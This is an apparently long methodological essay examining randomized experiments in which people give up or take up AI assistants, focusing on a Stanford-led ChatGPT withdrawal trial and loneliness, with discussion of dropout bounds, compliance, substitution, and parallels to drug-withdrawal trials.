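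The short break also does not remove the difference in pay. Each member of the two-week group could earn $80 for abstaining and each member of the control group $5.71, on top of $22.25 for the surveys in both groups. Expecting $80 may make people feel better or go out more, whether or not they use ChatGPT. Paying each member of the control group $80 for the single day would have removed this difference and cost up to about $24,000 more.

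The control group's break may also have effects of its own. At the follow-up, both groups reported less problematic AI use than before the trial. A single day without AI may have made people reconsider their habits, or answering repeated survey questions about them may have done so. If the day off did change the control group, the comparison between the groups understates the effect of the full two weeks.

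### How much dropout could change the result

Dropout was unequal even though the break was short. In the two-week group, 263 of 306 people (85.9%) completed the final survey, compared with 237 of 319 (74.3%) in the control group. At the follow-up two weeks later, the shares were 76% and 66%.

A gap of nearly 12 percentage points between the groups' dropout rates is unusual. Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra (2019), in *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments*, reviewed 96 field experiments in economics and found an average dropout rate of 15%, not much lower than the 20% here. But among the experiments that reported dropout for each group, 63% had a gap of less than 2 points, and only 11% had a gap of more than 5.

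Money may explain why the control group lost more people. In Development Impact's *Attrition rates typically aren't that different for the control group*, World Bank economist David McKenzie looked for patterns in 21 of his own evaluation papers. The largest gaps in attrition between groups, about 10 percentage points, came from programs that gave one group large grants, which disappointed the people who missed out. The sums in the Stanford-led trial were far smaller, but the control group had earned its $5.71 after one day, and only the survey fees were left to earn.

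Unequal dropout does not by itself prove that a result is biased. If people left for reasons unrelated to how their loneliness was changing, such as being busy or bored, the remaining participants would still give a fair comparison. Equal dropout can also hide a bias, for example if the loneliest people leave one group and the least lonely leave the other. Ghanem and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the groups' answers from before the experiment, separately for those who finished and those who left. Allcott and colleagues ran this test on 16 primary results, and 15 passed. For outcomes they could measure without a survey, such as voting records, they also compared estimates with and without the dropouts and found little difference. Zhao and colleagues could not make that second check on their main result because there are no comparable records of loneliness.

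Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a way to calculate the worst that dropout could have done. He needed it for a job-training experiment in which wages were known only for people who had found work. Applied to the Stanford-led trial, the method assumes that assignment to the two-week break kept some people in the study who would otherwise have left, and drove out nobody who would otherwise have stayed. The control group's finishers are then all people who would have finished in either group. The two-week group's finishers include such people plus some extra ones, who stayed only because of their assignment. The share of extra people is:

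*(share finishing in two-week group − share finishing in control group) / share finishing in two-week group = (0.859 − 0.743) / 0.859 = 0.135*

About 36 of the 263 finishers should not be in the comparison, but nobody can tell which ones, so we can only calculate the extremes. Removing the 36 loneliest gives the lowest possible average loneliness for the group, and removing the 36 least lonely gives the highest. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing 13.5% from one end moves the average by about 0.25 SD. The estimated effect at the end of the break was about −0.10 SD, so it could be anywhere from −0.35 to +0.15. The follow-up estimate of −0.16 could be anywhere from −0.42 to +0.09. Both ranges include zero, so dropout alone could account for either result, even before allowing for chance.

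Using people's initial answers would narrow this range. Trimming could then remove the people whose final loneliness was most extreme among those who started at the same level, and loneliness varies less among these people than across the whole group. If initial and final scores had a correlation of 0.8, and the dropout gap were the same at every starting level, trimming would move the average by about 0.15 SD instead of 0.25. The range would exclude zero only if the correlation exceeded 0.92.

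The range assumes that the two-week break caused nobody to drop out. That assumption could easily fail, and without it the range would be much wider. Someone who used ChatGPT on the third day, and so lost the $80, might have stopped answering surveys out of embarrassment, but would have finished the study if assigned to the control group. Lee describes a version of the method that allows for such people by trimming both groups. With these dropout rates, it moves the estimate by more than 0.8 SD in each direction, so it is useless here.

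Even a small gap in dropout matters when the effects are small. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, 91% of the deactivation group and 89% of the control group finished. Trimming about 2% from one end of a bell-shaped outcome would move its mean by 0.05 SD, roughly the size of the effect on mood. Only three of the 16 primary results on politics had a range, from trimming either end, that excluded zero: the effects of both platforms on participation, and Facebook's effect on votes for Trump. Recruiting more people would not narrow this range, although it would narrow the confidence interval.

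The extremes of these ranges are possible but unlikely. Dropout could explain the whole loneliness effect only if the 36 extra people ended up, on average, 0.73 SD less lonely than the group's other finishers, after adjusting for starting loneliness. People who stayed for $80 seem unlikely to differ that much, but a difference half that size is more plausible and would account for half the effect.

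Zhao and colleagues' mixed-effects model and weighted ANCOVA gave similar estimates, but both assume that the data are "missing at random." This means that people who left would have answered like those who stayed and were similar in the data the researchers had. If only half of the participants of a certain type finished, the ANCOVA counts each of those finishers about twice, to represent the people who left. Because both analyses rely on this assumption, their agreement cannot show that it is true.

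The repeated surveys make the assumption more plausible than it would be with only one survey before the break and one after, because many people who left had probably already reported how their first week went. The assumption would still fail if, for example, some members of the control group made new friends in the second week and lost interest in the study. Their earlier answers could not reflect those friendships, so the control group would look lonelier than it was.

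The only real solution is to lose fewer people, or at least to lose them more evenly across the groups. With an effect of 0.10 SD and the same completion rate in the two-week group, the simple range would exclude zero only if the gap in completion rates between the groups were below about 4 percentage points. Researchers could offer both groups a large bonus for completing the final survey, whether or not they had abstained, and put more effort into reaching people who stop responding. In a Nigerian business-grant experiment that McKenzie describes, the gap was 9.5 points in the first follow-up survey, and extra effort of this kind narrowed it in later rounds.

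## Blocking access, checking compliance and tracking substitutes

People who complete a withdrawal experiment may still have used the technology during it. No company can switch off every AI assistant the way Meta switched off Facebook accounts, so Zhao and colleagues relied on their Chrome extension to block assistants and check compliance.

The extension blocked every page of the 36 assistant websites and read the list of recent conversations that ChatGPT keeps for each account. Because the list includes conversations from all of a user's devices, the team could detect ChatGPT use on a phone, although the extension could not block it. Sending even one message during the assigned break counted as a violation, as did a participant's report of using an assistant.

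This left several ways to use AI undetected. Using the Claude or Gemini app on a phone, or a second ChatGPT account, would leave no trace in the original ChatGPT account. Many participants probably had such an alternative. The Stanford-led trial recruited from the website Prolific. Among 408 weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), 76.5% also used another AI service more than once a month.

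Private browsing can be another gap, because Chrome extensions do not work in "incognito" windows unless the user allows it. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment with a similar extension and required participants to allow it in incognito windows during installation.

Self-reports can fill some of these gaps, but members of the two-week group earned their $80 only if they complied, which gave them a reason not to report lapses. Agarwal and Sen asked about compliance after paying the bonus and told participants that their answers would not affect their pay.

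### AI inside search engines and office software

Blocking web addresses works poorly when AI is only one part of a page. Many people write documents and email in programs with a built-in assistant, and blocking these programs' addresses would also cut them off from their work. Search engines pose the same problem. Google places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many results, and an extension that blocks whole addresses cannot remove the summary without blocking Google.

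Google's AI summaries have become common. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 Google users in spring 2025 and found a summary on about 18% of searches. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment in January and February 2026, the figure was about 42%. The samples differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest rapid growth. Participants in its two main groups made about 91 searches each in two weeks. At those rates, someone who gave up ChatGPT but kept using Google would still see nearly three AI summaries a day.

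Agarwal and Sen's extension removed the summaries without blocking the page. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension deleted each summary and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group of 396 saw Google's normal results. On searches that triggered a summary, hiding it raised clicks to outside websites from 0.38 to 0.61 per search. People whose summaries were hidden searched about as often as the control group and were about as satisfied with their searches.

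More than 95% of both groups noticed no change or were unsure. Researchers can therefore withdraw this kind of AI almost unnoticed, which largely prevents participants from guessing what effect they are supposed to report. A visible change was much harder to impose. The remaining 295 participants had every Google search redirected to a conversational AI interface, and many removed the extension or installed another one to get around the redirect.

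A withdrawal experiment should leave AI search summaries in place if it is meant to measure the effect of giving up assistants while using the rest of the internet as usual, and hide them if it is meant to come closer to measuring the effect of giving up generative AI altogether. The choice matters most for beliefs, which the summaries can change. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,004 people in which summaries shifted attitudes and policy support on disputed health issues. If people without ChatGPT ask Google the same questions and read its AI summaries, the experiment could show no effect on their beliefs even if AI has a large one.

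### From the assignment effect to the effect of abstaining

Of the 263 people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 214 (81%) had no known violation. In the control group, 92% of those who finished complied with their single day off AI. The assignment effect of −0.099 SD on loneliness is therefore an average that includes some people who did not fully give up AI.

To see why researchers divide the assignment effect by the reduction in use, suppose at first that each person either abstains completely or uses assistants as usual. Let *s* be the share of people who abstain if assigned to do so and otherwise carry on as usual. Everyone else behaves the same way under either assignment, so the assignment does not change their outcomes. The average over the whole group is then:

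*assignment effect = s × effect of abstaining + (1 − s) × 0*

Dividing both sides by *s* gives:

*effect of abstaining = assignment effect / s*

Researchers can't tell exactly which participants make up this share, because each person is observed under only one assignment. But they can estimate its size as the difference in abstention rates between the groups.

The calculation requires more than random assignment. *Coarsening Bias* (Marshall, 2016) sets out the conditions formally. Assignment must affect the outcome only by changing use, so the $80 itself must have no effect on it. No participant can do the opposite of what their assignment encourages, for example by using ChatGPT more because they are annoyed at being told to stop. One participant's assignment must not affect another's outcome. Assignment must also change use, preferably by a lot, because the calculation divides by that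 change, and dividing by a number close to zero makes the result very imprecise.

In practice, people who slip usually still use the technology less than they otherwise would. Allcott and colleagues allowed for this with a graded measure of how far each person had cut down:

*D = (control group's average use − own use) / control group's average use*

They defined use as the share of days on which a person viewed at least five pieces of content on the platform. Someone with no such days has a *D* of 1, and someone with as many as the control group average has a *D* of 0. If the control group averaged 90% of days and one participant 18%, that participant's *D* is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.90 = 0.8.

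Because *D* averages zero in the control group, the average *D* in the withdrawal group is the proportion by which assignment cut use. Dividing by this average instead of *s* gives the effect of going from average use to none among people who cut down because of the payment, if each further cut in use has the same effect. Counting days is still crude, because a person who went from an hour of Facebook a day to two minutes might have a *D* of zero.

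If every violation is treated as a complete failure to abstain, the estimated effect of abstaining on loneliness is −0.099 / 0.81, or −0.12 SD. But a single message in fourteen days could count as a violation. If the 19% of participants with violations cut their use by 70%, the average cut was 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.70 = 0.94, and the effect of abstaining would be −0.099 / 0.94, or −0.105 SD.

The larger figure overcorrects because dividing by 0.81 counts people who slipped as if they had never cut down. Someone who sent ChatGPT one message on the ninth day may have spent the rest of the fortnight asking friends for help and become less lonely as a result. That improvement is included in the −0.099, so the division wrongly attributes it to the people who abstained completely.

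Marshall proves that this kind of all-or-nothing coding exaggerates an effect whenever smaller changes in use also move the outcome in the same direction. In Marshall's example from Britain, recording only whether people had completed high school, instead of their years of schooling, tripled the estimated effect of education on voting Conservative. For loneliness, 0.81 would be the right divisor only if cutting down had no benefit until people stopped completely. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people gain from each conversation an assistant would have replaced.

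Undetected use moves the estimate in the other direction. If members of the two-week group replaced a fifth of their normal AI use with assistants the team could not observe, the divisor would fall from 0.94 to 0.74 and the effect would grow to −0.13 SD. The compliance rate also covers only people who completed the final survey, and those who dropped out may have complied less.

All of these estimates lie well inside the original confidence interval, so imperfect compliance matters less here than chance. Dividing also widens the interval by the same factor as it enlarges the estimate, so the corrected effect is no more certain than the original. Counting messages each day of the break, across as many assistants as possible, would replace the guess of 70% with a measurement.

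### What people do instead

A withdrawal experiment compares the assistant with whatever people do or use in its place. If people who lose ChatGPT score lower on a news quiz than people who keep it, then people learned more with ChatGPT than with its substitutes, but they may not have learned much from either.

In 2020, Allcott and colleagues tracked app use among participants who agreed to it. The control group spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app. People who left Facebook spent about 2 more minutes a day on Instagram, 8 more on other social media apps and 1 more on news apps, together equal to about 26% of those 43 minutes. The control group spent 16 minutes a day on Instagram, and people who left Instagram spent about 57% of that time on the same kinds of apps. The rest of the time went to apps and activities that the researchers did not observe.

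Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, tracked more of this time by monitoring the phones of randomly chosen users whom they paid to use Facebook or Instagram less. About 39% of the time taken from Facebook, and 29% of the time taken from Instagram, went to activities other than phone apps. Only 6% of the Facebook time went to Instagram and Snapchat, less than went to games. The researchers worked for Meta in an antitrust case, and the result favored the company's argument that it competes with many kinds of activity. But Aridor (2025), in *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, also found that people who lost access to Instagram or YouTube on their phones turned to several kinds of apps and to offline activities.

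Researchers who track only the most similar products will therefore miss much of what people do instead. People may not treat search engines as an alternative to AI assistants, even though search is the obvious product to track. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) studied OpenAI's release of web search in ChatGPT to all its users. Households that gained access used ChatGPT more, relative to a comparison group of Gemini users, but their conventional searches did not detectably fall. People who lose an assistant may behave differently from people who gain a feature, but researchers cannot assume that people who lose ChatGPT will take most of their questions to Google.

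Time is also a poor measure of substitution between assistants and other help, because a question that takes a minute to ask ChatGPT may take half an hour to discuss with a colleague, or the person may never ask it. Recording what happened to each task is more useful.

| What people do instead | Likely consequences | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web | Beliefs depend on the pages they read, with little extra social contact | Browsing history, including any AI summaries |
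| Ask a colleague or friend | More social contact, and answers only as good as the helper's knowledge | Short diary entries at the time |
| Do the task alone | More practice, but probably slower work | Time spent on each task and saved drafts |
| Postpone or abandon the task | More free time during the break, but less finished work | A task list written before the break and checked afterward |
| Use AI somewhere else | Smaller differences between the groups | Phone app logs and records from several assistants |

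Suppose two experiments both find that a break from AI makes people less lonely. In one, participants ask colleagues for help, so the result would support the idea that assistants replace useful conversations. In the other, they abandon half their tasks and spend the evenings with friends. That result would mostly show that people see more of their friends when they do less work, and the benefit might disappear once the deadlines arrived.

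Total working time cannot distinguish these cases. In the South Korean diary study, an English teacher needed so much longer to find materials that she had to change her schedule or work overtime, while a student gave up organizing information. Across a large group, extra hours and abandoned tasks could cancel out. The Stanford-led trial detected no change in working time, but participants' work could still have been disrupted considerably.

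Participants can keep a diary of what they do when they miss the assistant. Oh and colleagues asked participants to open a web page whenever they felt the urge to use a language model and describe the situation and their feelings, with at least five entries a day. Ten people produced 200 entries over four days, an average of exactly the required minimum, so the total is a poor measure of how often people wanted help. A larger trial could instead ask about a few randomly chosen moments each day and compare the answers with browsing and phone records. Such detailed monitoring intrudes on participants' privacy and may change how they behave.

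### When only one group can use AI to answer the survey

After its day off, the control group in the Stanford-led trial could use ChatGPT to fill in the surveys, but the two-week group could not, at least in Chrome. If enough people in the control group did this, the two groups' answers would differ even if the longer block had no effect on people's lives.

Sehgal and colleagues measured how often people use ChatGPT to help answer studies by matching participants' ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records. Of the 408 weekly ChatGPT users, 68% had done this at least once. But only 1% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026 involved such help, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the cases. About 55% of the assisted submissions involved a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or preference, and about 53% involved a fixed format, such as a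 rating or a choice from a list.

If 1% of control participants gave AI-written answers, this could hardly explain the loneliness result. To produce a gap of 0.099 SD between the groups, the answers would have to make those participants look almost 10 SD lonelier than they were. The rate may have been higher in the trial, because people who use ChatGPT more each day are also more likely to use it on studies, and the trial excluded light users. But even at 4%, the answers would have to overstate loneliness by about 2.5 SD. The difference in loneliness also remained at the follow-up, when both groups were free to use AI again.

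A quiz is much more vulnerable. If 5% of the control group looked up the answers with ChatGPT and scored 2 SD higher as a result, the control group's average would rise by 0.10 SD. Giving up assistants would then seem to reduce knowledge by as much as giving up Facebook reduced news knowledge in 2020, even if nobody had learned or forgotten anything.

Telling people not to use AI may not stop them. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment that twice told its control group not to consult outside sources and warned anyone who left the page. During the task, 31% left anyway. The researchers found direct signs of AI use, such as pasted fragments of a chatbot conversation, for 6% of the control group, and suspiciously sudden jumps in word count for another 7%. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports stricter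 precautions with Prolific workers, including full-screen mode, limits on pasting text and a question to check that participants had read the AI policy. These measures don't prevent someone from typing in an answer from a phone.

Researchers could block assistants for both groups during every survey, which would at least treat the groups alike. For tests of knowledge or skill, supervising participants is safer. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) brought 211 undergraduates into computer labs, had them put their phones away, and checked AI use through observers, ChatGPT logs and the students' own reports. About 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so, compared with almost none of those who were not.

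## Why stopping use does not measure the effect of starting it

Parents, employers and governments usually want to know what years of using an assistant do to people. Even with perfect compliance and no dropout, a withdrawal experiment measures only what happens when people who have already used one for years stop for a short time.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, compares two imaginary trials of teenagers. In the joining trial, researchers recruit teenagers who have never used social media and encourage a random half to start. In the quitting trial, they recruit teenagers who have used it daily for two years and assign a random half to stop. Both trials measure symptoms of depression three weeks later. Alice, a participant in the quitting trial, joined social media young and got into the habit of comparing herself with classmates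 and influencers. Three weeks away may hardly weaken that habit. Bill, who starts using social media in the joining trial, may develop the same habit within three weeks. Joining could then harm Bill much more than quitting helps Alice.

The length of the trial matters too, and Felton combines the two issues by writing each comparison as a pair of histories. The debate about social media concerns a 16-year-old who has used it for two years, compared with the same person if they had never used it. Published experiments instead compare two years and three weeks of use with two years of use followed by three weeks without. (Felton also discusses a difference of scale, between one person quitting and a whole school quitting.)

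The same distinction applies to someone who started using an assistant two years ago.

| Question | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| What has using an assistant done to this person? | Two years of use | Two years without use |
| What does a two-week break do? | Two years and two weeks of use | Two years of use, then two weeks without |

In the bottom row, the first two years are the same in both histories. If the assistant changed the person during those years in a way that two weeks cannot undo, the change is present in both outcomes and cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other.

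### How much of an effect a short break can reveal

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that years of using an assistant have raised a person's loneliness by an amount *E*, and that after the person stops, the effect halves every *h* weeks. After *T* weeks, *E* × 2^(−*T*/*h*) remains. Someone who kept using the assistant still has the whole of *E*, so the experiment measures the difference:

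*effect of the break = E × (1 − 2^(−T/h))*

In the Stanford-led trial, a two-week break reduced loneliness by about 0.10 SD. The table shows the total effect this would imply for different half-lives.

| Half-life of the effect | Share that a two-week break reveals | Total effect implied by 0.10 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 96% | 0.10 SD |
| 2 weeks | 50% | 0.20 SD |
| 8 weeks | 16% | 0.63 SD |
| 26 weeks | 5% | 1.9 SD |

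The last row is hard to believe because an effect of 1.9 SD would have moved a typical user from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 97th, which people would probably have noticed without an experiment. Effects of 0.20 SD and 0.63 SD are both possible, and the second is three times the first.

Zhao and colleagues' main estimate of 0.10 SD is an average over four surveys, taken about 3, 7, 10 and 14 days into the break, but the table treats it as a measurement from the last day. If the effect has a half-life of two weeks, an average of 33% of it would have faded by the time of those surveys, which raises the implied total from 0.20 SD to 0.30 SD.

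The model also assumes that *E* has stopped growing. Suppose instead that the effect builds up as gradually as it fades, so that every *h* weeks of use closes half of the remaining distance to a ceiling, which *E* now stands for. After *L* weeks of use, a person has reached *E* × (1 − 2^(−*L*/*h*)). If they continue for *T* more weeks, *L* becomes *L* + *T*. If they stop, what they have reached shrinks by the factor 2^(−*T*/*h*). Subtracting one from the other gives:

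*E × (1 − 2^(−(L+T)/h)) − E × (1 − 2^(−L/h)) × 2^(−T/h) = E × (1 − 2^(−T/h))*

The result does not depend on *L*, the length of past use, so it also holds for someone who has never used an assistant and then uses one for *T* weeks. In this model, the effects of starting and stopping are equal in size and opposite in direction after two weeks, and a short trial of starting measures no more of the long-term effect than a short trial of stopping.

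Alice and Bill do not fit this model, because their habit forms faster than it fades. The Stanford-led trial does not fit it well either. The model predicts the same drop in loneliness however long people have used an assistant, but the drop was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer. Perhaps effects build up and fade in a more complicated way, or perhaps early adopters differ from later users in other respects.

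Some effects may never fade. Someone who stopped calling a friend two years ago, because they had begun asking ChatGPT the questions the two used to discuss, may have lost that friendship. Someone who chose a career with an assistant's advice will still have that career after two weeks without the assistant. Benefits can last too. A person who learned how to read a contract from ChatGPT can still read one during the break. A withdrawal experiment that finds no effect therefore can't rule out lasting harm or benefit, however many people take part.

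### Measuring more than once

Researchers can learn something about the half-life of an effect of use from the timing of changes during a break. In the model, if the effect of use fades within a day or two, the effect of the break reaches almost its full size in the first week and then levels off. If the half-life is two weeks, the effect of the break is 1.7 times as large on day 14 as on day 7, and if the half-life is 26 weeks, it is almost twice as large. Surveys on those two days can therefore separate fast effects from slow ones, but they would need enormous samples to distinguish a half-life of two weeks from one of 26 weeks.

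A longer break would better distinguish the two half-lives. If the effect is 0.10 SD after two weeks, the model predicts 0.19 SD after eight weeks for the shorter half-life and 0.37 SD for the longer one. Researchers could randomly assign people to breaks of two, four or eight weeks and compare the results, although more people would refuse the longer breaks or end them early. The effect might also shrink with time. Felton points out that quitting may improve people's mood only while it is new, after which they return to their usual level of well-being.

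The daily surveys in the Stanford-led trial suggest that two weeks was too short to see the full effect on social contact. On average, the two-week group's number of daily interactions rose by 0.15 SD relative to the control group's, and this gap widened by about 0.014 SD a day. The gap in time spent socializing widened by about 0.024 SD a day. Over 14 days, these trends add up to roughly 0.2 SD and 0.3 SD, with no sign in the fitted trend that people had settled into a new routine. (A straight line can't show leveling off, so this is only a hint.)

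Surveys after the break provide a second test, because the groups should become similar again as people return to their assistants. After two weeks, half of the difference would remain if the half-life were two weeks, and 95% would remain if it were 26 weeks. The difference in loneliness was larger at the follow-up than during the break, which seems to favor a slow return. But its wide confidence interval includes the predictions of both half-lives, and people in the two-week group said they were still using AI less, so they may not have returned to their old habits. Further surveys after three and six months, with records of AI use, would make this test much more useful.

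### Randomized withdrawal in medicine

Medical researchers have used a similar design since the 1970s. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Approval of Human Drugs* (2019) describes it. Patients who seem to have responded to a drug are randomly assigned to continue it or switch to a placebo. The design can provide evidence that a drug still works after long use without leaving sick people on a placebo for months, and patients can leave the trial as soon as their illness returns.

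One of the FDA's examples closely resembles the AI trial. It involved 55 people who had taken the drug sodium oxybate for 7 to 44 months to prevent cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle control. For two weeks, 26 continued with the drug and 29 received a placebo. The median number of attacks rose by 21 in the placebo group and did not change in the other. Two weeks were enough to show the drug's benefit because the attacks returned within that time. If a drug's benefit took a year to fade, the same trial would have shown almost no effect.

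Patients in randomized withdrawal trials of drugs usually do not know whether they are still receiving the treatment, whereas people who give up ChatGPT do. But both kinds of experiment leave out people for whom the treatment worked badly. The FDA describes two large trials of carvedilol, a heart drug, in which researchers first gave everyone the drug and then excluded those who could not tolerate it, some of whom died. The results were valid for the people who remained, but made carvedilol look easier to tolerate than it would be for new patients. Similarly, an experiment that requires 15 minutes of ChatGPT use a day leaves out people who tried it, found it useless or upsetting, and stopped, so its results may not apply to a typical person who starts using an assistant.

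### The dispute over antidepressants

The FDA calls randomized withdrawal the standard way to test whether psychiatric drugs prevent depression, psychosis or anxiety from returning. In antidepressant trials, patients who recovered on the drug usually relapse less often if they keep taking it. *Discontinuation of antidepressants after remission with antidepressant medication in major depressive disorder* cites a pooled analysis of 15 studies submitted to the FDA, in which the relapse rate was about 20% lower among patients who stayed on the drug.

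Critics doubt that this difference shows that the drug prevents relapse. Stopping an antidepressant can cause psychological withdrawal symptoms, which a doctor may mistake for a relapse. *Methodological Flaws, Conflicts of Interest, and Scientific Fallacies* objects to the sudden switch to placebo, and contrasts these trials with trials that follow patients who responded to either the drug or a placebo from the start. A meta-analysis of the second type found no difference in remission after six to eight months. The paper also raises the possibility that taking antidepressants makes later relapse more likely. If so, some patients in the placebo group relapse because they once took the drug, and would have stayed well if they had recovered without it. Withdrawal trials can't test this because everyone in them has taken the drug.

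The evidence on whether doctors confuse withdrawal with relapse is mixed. *Trajectories of relapse in randomized placebo-controlled trials of treatment discontinuation* compared how depression scores changed over time in four trials and found similar patterns on the drug and on placebo, which suggests that stopping does not produce a distinctive kind of relapse. In *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?*, 103 patients reduced their dose over an average of 50 days. About 29% had a withdrawal syndrome and 35% relapsed, but a model using withdrawal symptoms and an anxiety score was almost useless for predicting who would relapse. If doctors often mistook withdrawal for relapse, the symptoms should have been a good predictor. However, these patients stopped slowly, and critics are mainly concerned about trials in which patients stop suddenly.

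The speed of stopping antidepressants seems to matter. epocrates' *What's the best way to deprescribe antidepressants?* (2025) summarizes a meta-analysis of 76 trials with 17,379 adults. Patients who reduced their dose slowly and received psychological support relapsed no more often than those who continued, and about half as often as those who stopped suddenly or quickly. The support may explain part of the difference, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and network meta-analysis of antidepressant deprescribing strategies*, the psychiatrist Christiaan Vinkers says that sudden stopping clearly carries a higher risk, but that the certainty of the evidence is mixed.

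Some researchers have responded by stopping treatment more slowly and following patients for longer. The British ANTLER trial recruited 478 patients, and *Do antidepressants change our interpretations of facial emotions?* reports that those who came off their medication did so over eight weeks. According to the trial's protocol, *A randomised controlled trial assessing the use of citalopram, sertraline, fluoxetine*, the researchers planned follow-ups at 6, 12, 26, 39 and 52 weeks, which lets them see whether differences from the first weeks last.

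### The first days without an assistant

The participants in the Stanford-led trial stopped using AI all at once. Someone who has drafted every work email with ChatGPT for two years has to find another way to write them on the first morning of the break. Stopping may make that person slow and irritated, and they may ask colleagues for help until they have a new routine. A colleague who never used an assistant already has a routine and doesn't go through this disruption, so measuring it does not measure how starting to use ChatGPT affects people.

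Disruption could bias the results in either direction. Irritation in the first days could hide an improvement in mood, which might be one reason the trial found no significant change in emotional state. Asking other people for help more often could make participants more sociable for a few days and exaggerate the long-term benefit of not having an assistant.

Psychiatrists face a similar problem when a patient feels worse after stopping a drug. *Deprescription of Psychotropics in Children and Adolescents* lists three signs for telling withdrawal from relapse. Withdrawal usually begins within hours or days, while relapse tends to take weeks or months. Withdrawal often brings symptoms that the original illness did not have, such as dizziness. Withdrawal symptoms usually clear up within days if the patient soon restarts the drug, whereas relapse takes weeks to improve. None of these signs is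 certain, since withdrawal can be delayed and its most common symptoms are psychological.

Disruption from losing an assistant should be worst in the first days and disappear soon after the assistant returns. But in the Stanford-led trial, the gap in daily contacts grew during the break, and the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after it ended. A burst of requests for help in the first few days would not produce that pattern. The trial's daily mood reports could show whether people felt worse at first and then recovered, which an average over the whole break would hide.

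A future experiment could test for disruption by adding a group that cuts down gradually, for example from normal use to none over four weeks, before its two weeks without AI. If this group ended up the same as a group that stopped overnight, disruption would matter little. If only the sudden stop changed people's mood or contacts, the experiment would mostly have measured the shock of stopping.

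### Trials that assign people to use AI

Assigned-use experiments avoid this problem because nobody has to give anything up, but most of them do not measure the effect of starting to use an assistant either. One example is the French trial of daily personal conversations with AI. Its public registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), specified that the control group would keep up its usual AI use. The trial therefore compares people's existing habits, which may range from no AI use to years of it, with the same habits plus a daily conversation about personal matters.

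The result for people who had never used AI would come closest to that of a trial in which people start using it. The researchers recorded earlier AI use, but they plan to break down the results only by other traits, such as age, gender and initial loneliness.

Before the trial, Fréget and colleagues gave reasons to expect either outcome. Daily conversations might help people make sense of their worries and give them more energy for friends, or might encourage brooding and replace time spent with other people. The rise in loneliness favored the second view. Yet Osmonbekov reports that participants enjoyed the conversations, so people's opinion of a chat is a poor guide to its effect on their social lives. In a trial designed to detect 0.06 SD, a rise in loneliness can be statistically clear but still smaller than the 0.10 SD drop in the American trial.

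Two shorter experiments were more favorable to AI, at least in the short run. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week study of students who chatted with a bot, texted an unfamiliar first-year student or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot reduced negative mood more than the journal did, but only students who texted another student became less lonely. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of research on companion chatbots, reports that a week of daily use of a chatbot that researchers had programmed to be caring and friendly eased loneliness, though the effect was temporary without longer use. A conversation with a chatbot may comfort someone today and still leave them with fewer people to talk to next month, which is one reason to measure loneliness weeks after an experiment begins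 and again after it ends.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition.

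Neither finding shows what chatbot use does to people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the random assignment compares only different versions of it. If the 981 people were split evenly, about 327 used each type of voice or text, and a simple comparison of two such groups would reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. It could easily have missed an effect the size of the one in the American trial. Lonely people may also turn to a chatbot more often, so the link with heavy use has the same weakness as the surveys of heavy Facebook users. Fang similarly warned in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness* that the researchers had not controlled how long people used the chatbot and had no comparison group without one.

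| Trial | What people did | Compared with | Length | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Stopped using AI assistants | Stopping for one day | 2 weeks | Lower |
| Fréget and colleagues | Had daily personal conversations with AI | Usual AI use | 28 days | Higher |
| Fang and colleagues | Used one version of a chatbot | Using another version | 4 weeks | No significant difference |
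| UBC News | Chatted with a bot | Writing in a journal or texting a student | 2 weeks | Not reduced |

In both the American and French trials, less AI use went with less loneliness, and many possible errors would not produce this agreement. If changing one's habits for a study were enough to make people less lonely, loneliness should have fallen in both trials. Instead, it fell in the American trial, where people gave up AI, and rose in the French trial, where they used more of it. Disruption from losing an assistant can't explain the French result, because nobody there lost one. Unequal dropout is also a less likely explanation in France, where a pilot study with 1,000 people found no difference in dropout between the groups.

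The same error could explain both results, since participants in either country who believed that AI makes people lonely may have answered the surveys accordingly. Researchers could check this by asking participants at the start how they expect AI to affect them, then testing whether the effect appears only among those who expect harm.

Even without that problem, the French trial would not be a replication of the American one, because the two concern different uses of AI. A replication repeats the same comparison, so a different result would count against the original. If the French trial had found no effect, the American result would have lost little credibility, so the effect it did find adds only a little. A second withdrawal experiment, with more participants and the same loneliness questionnaire, would be a much harder test of the American result.
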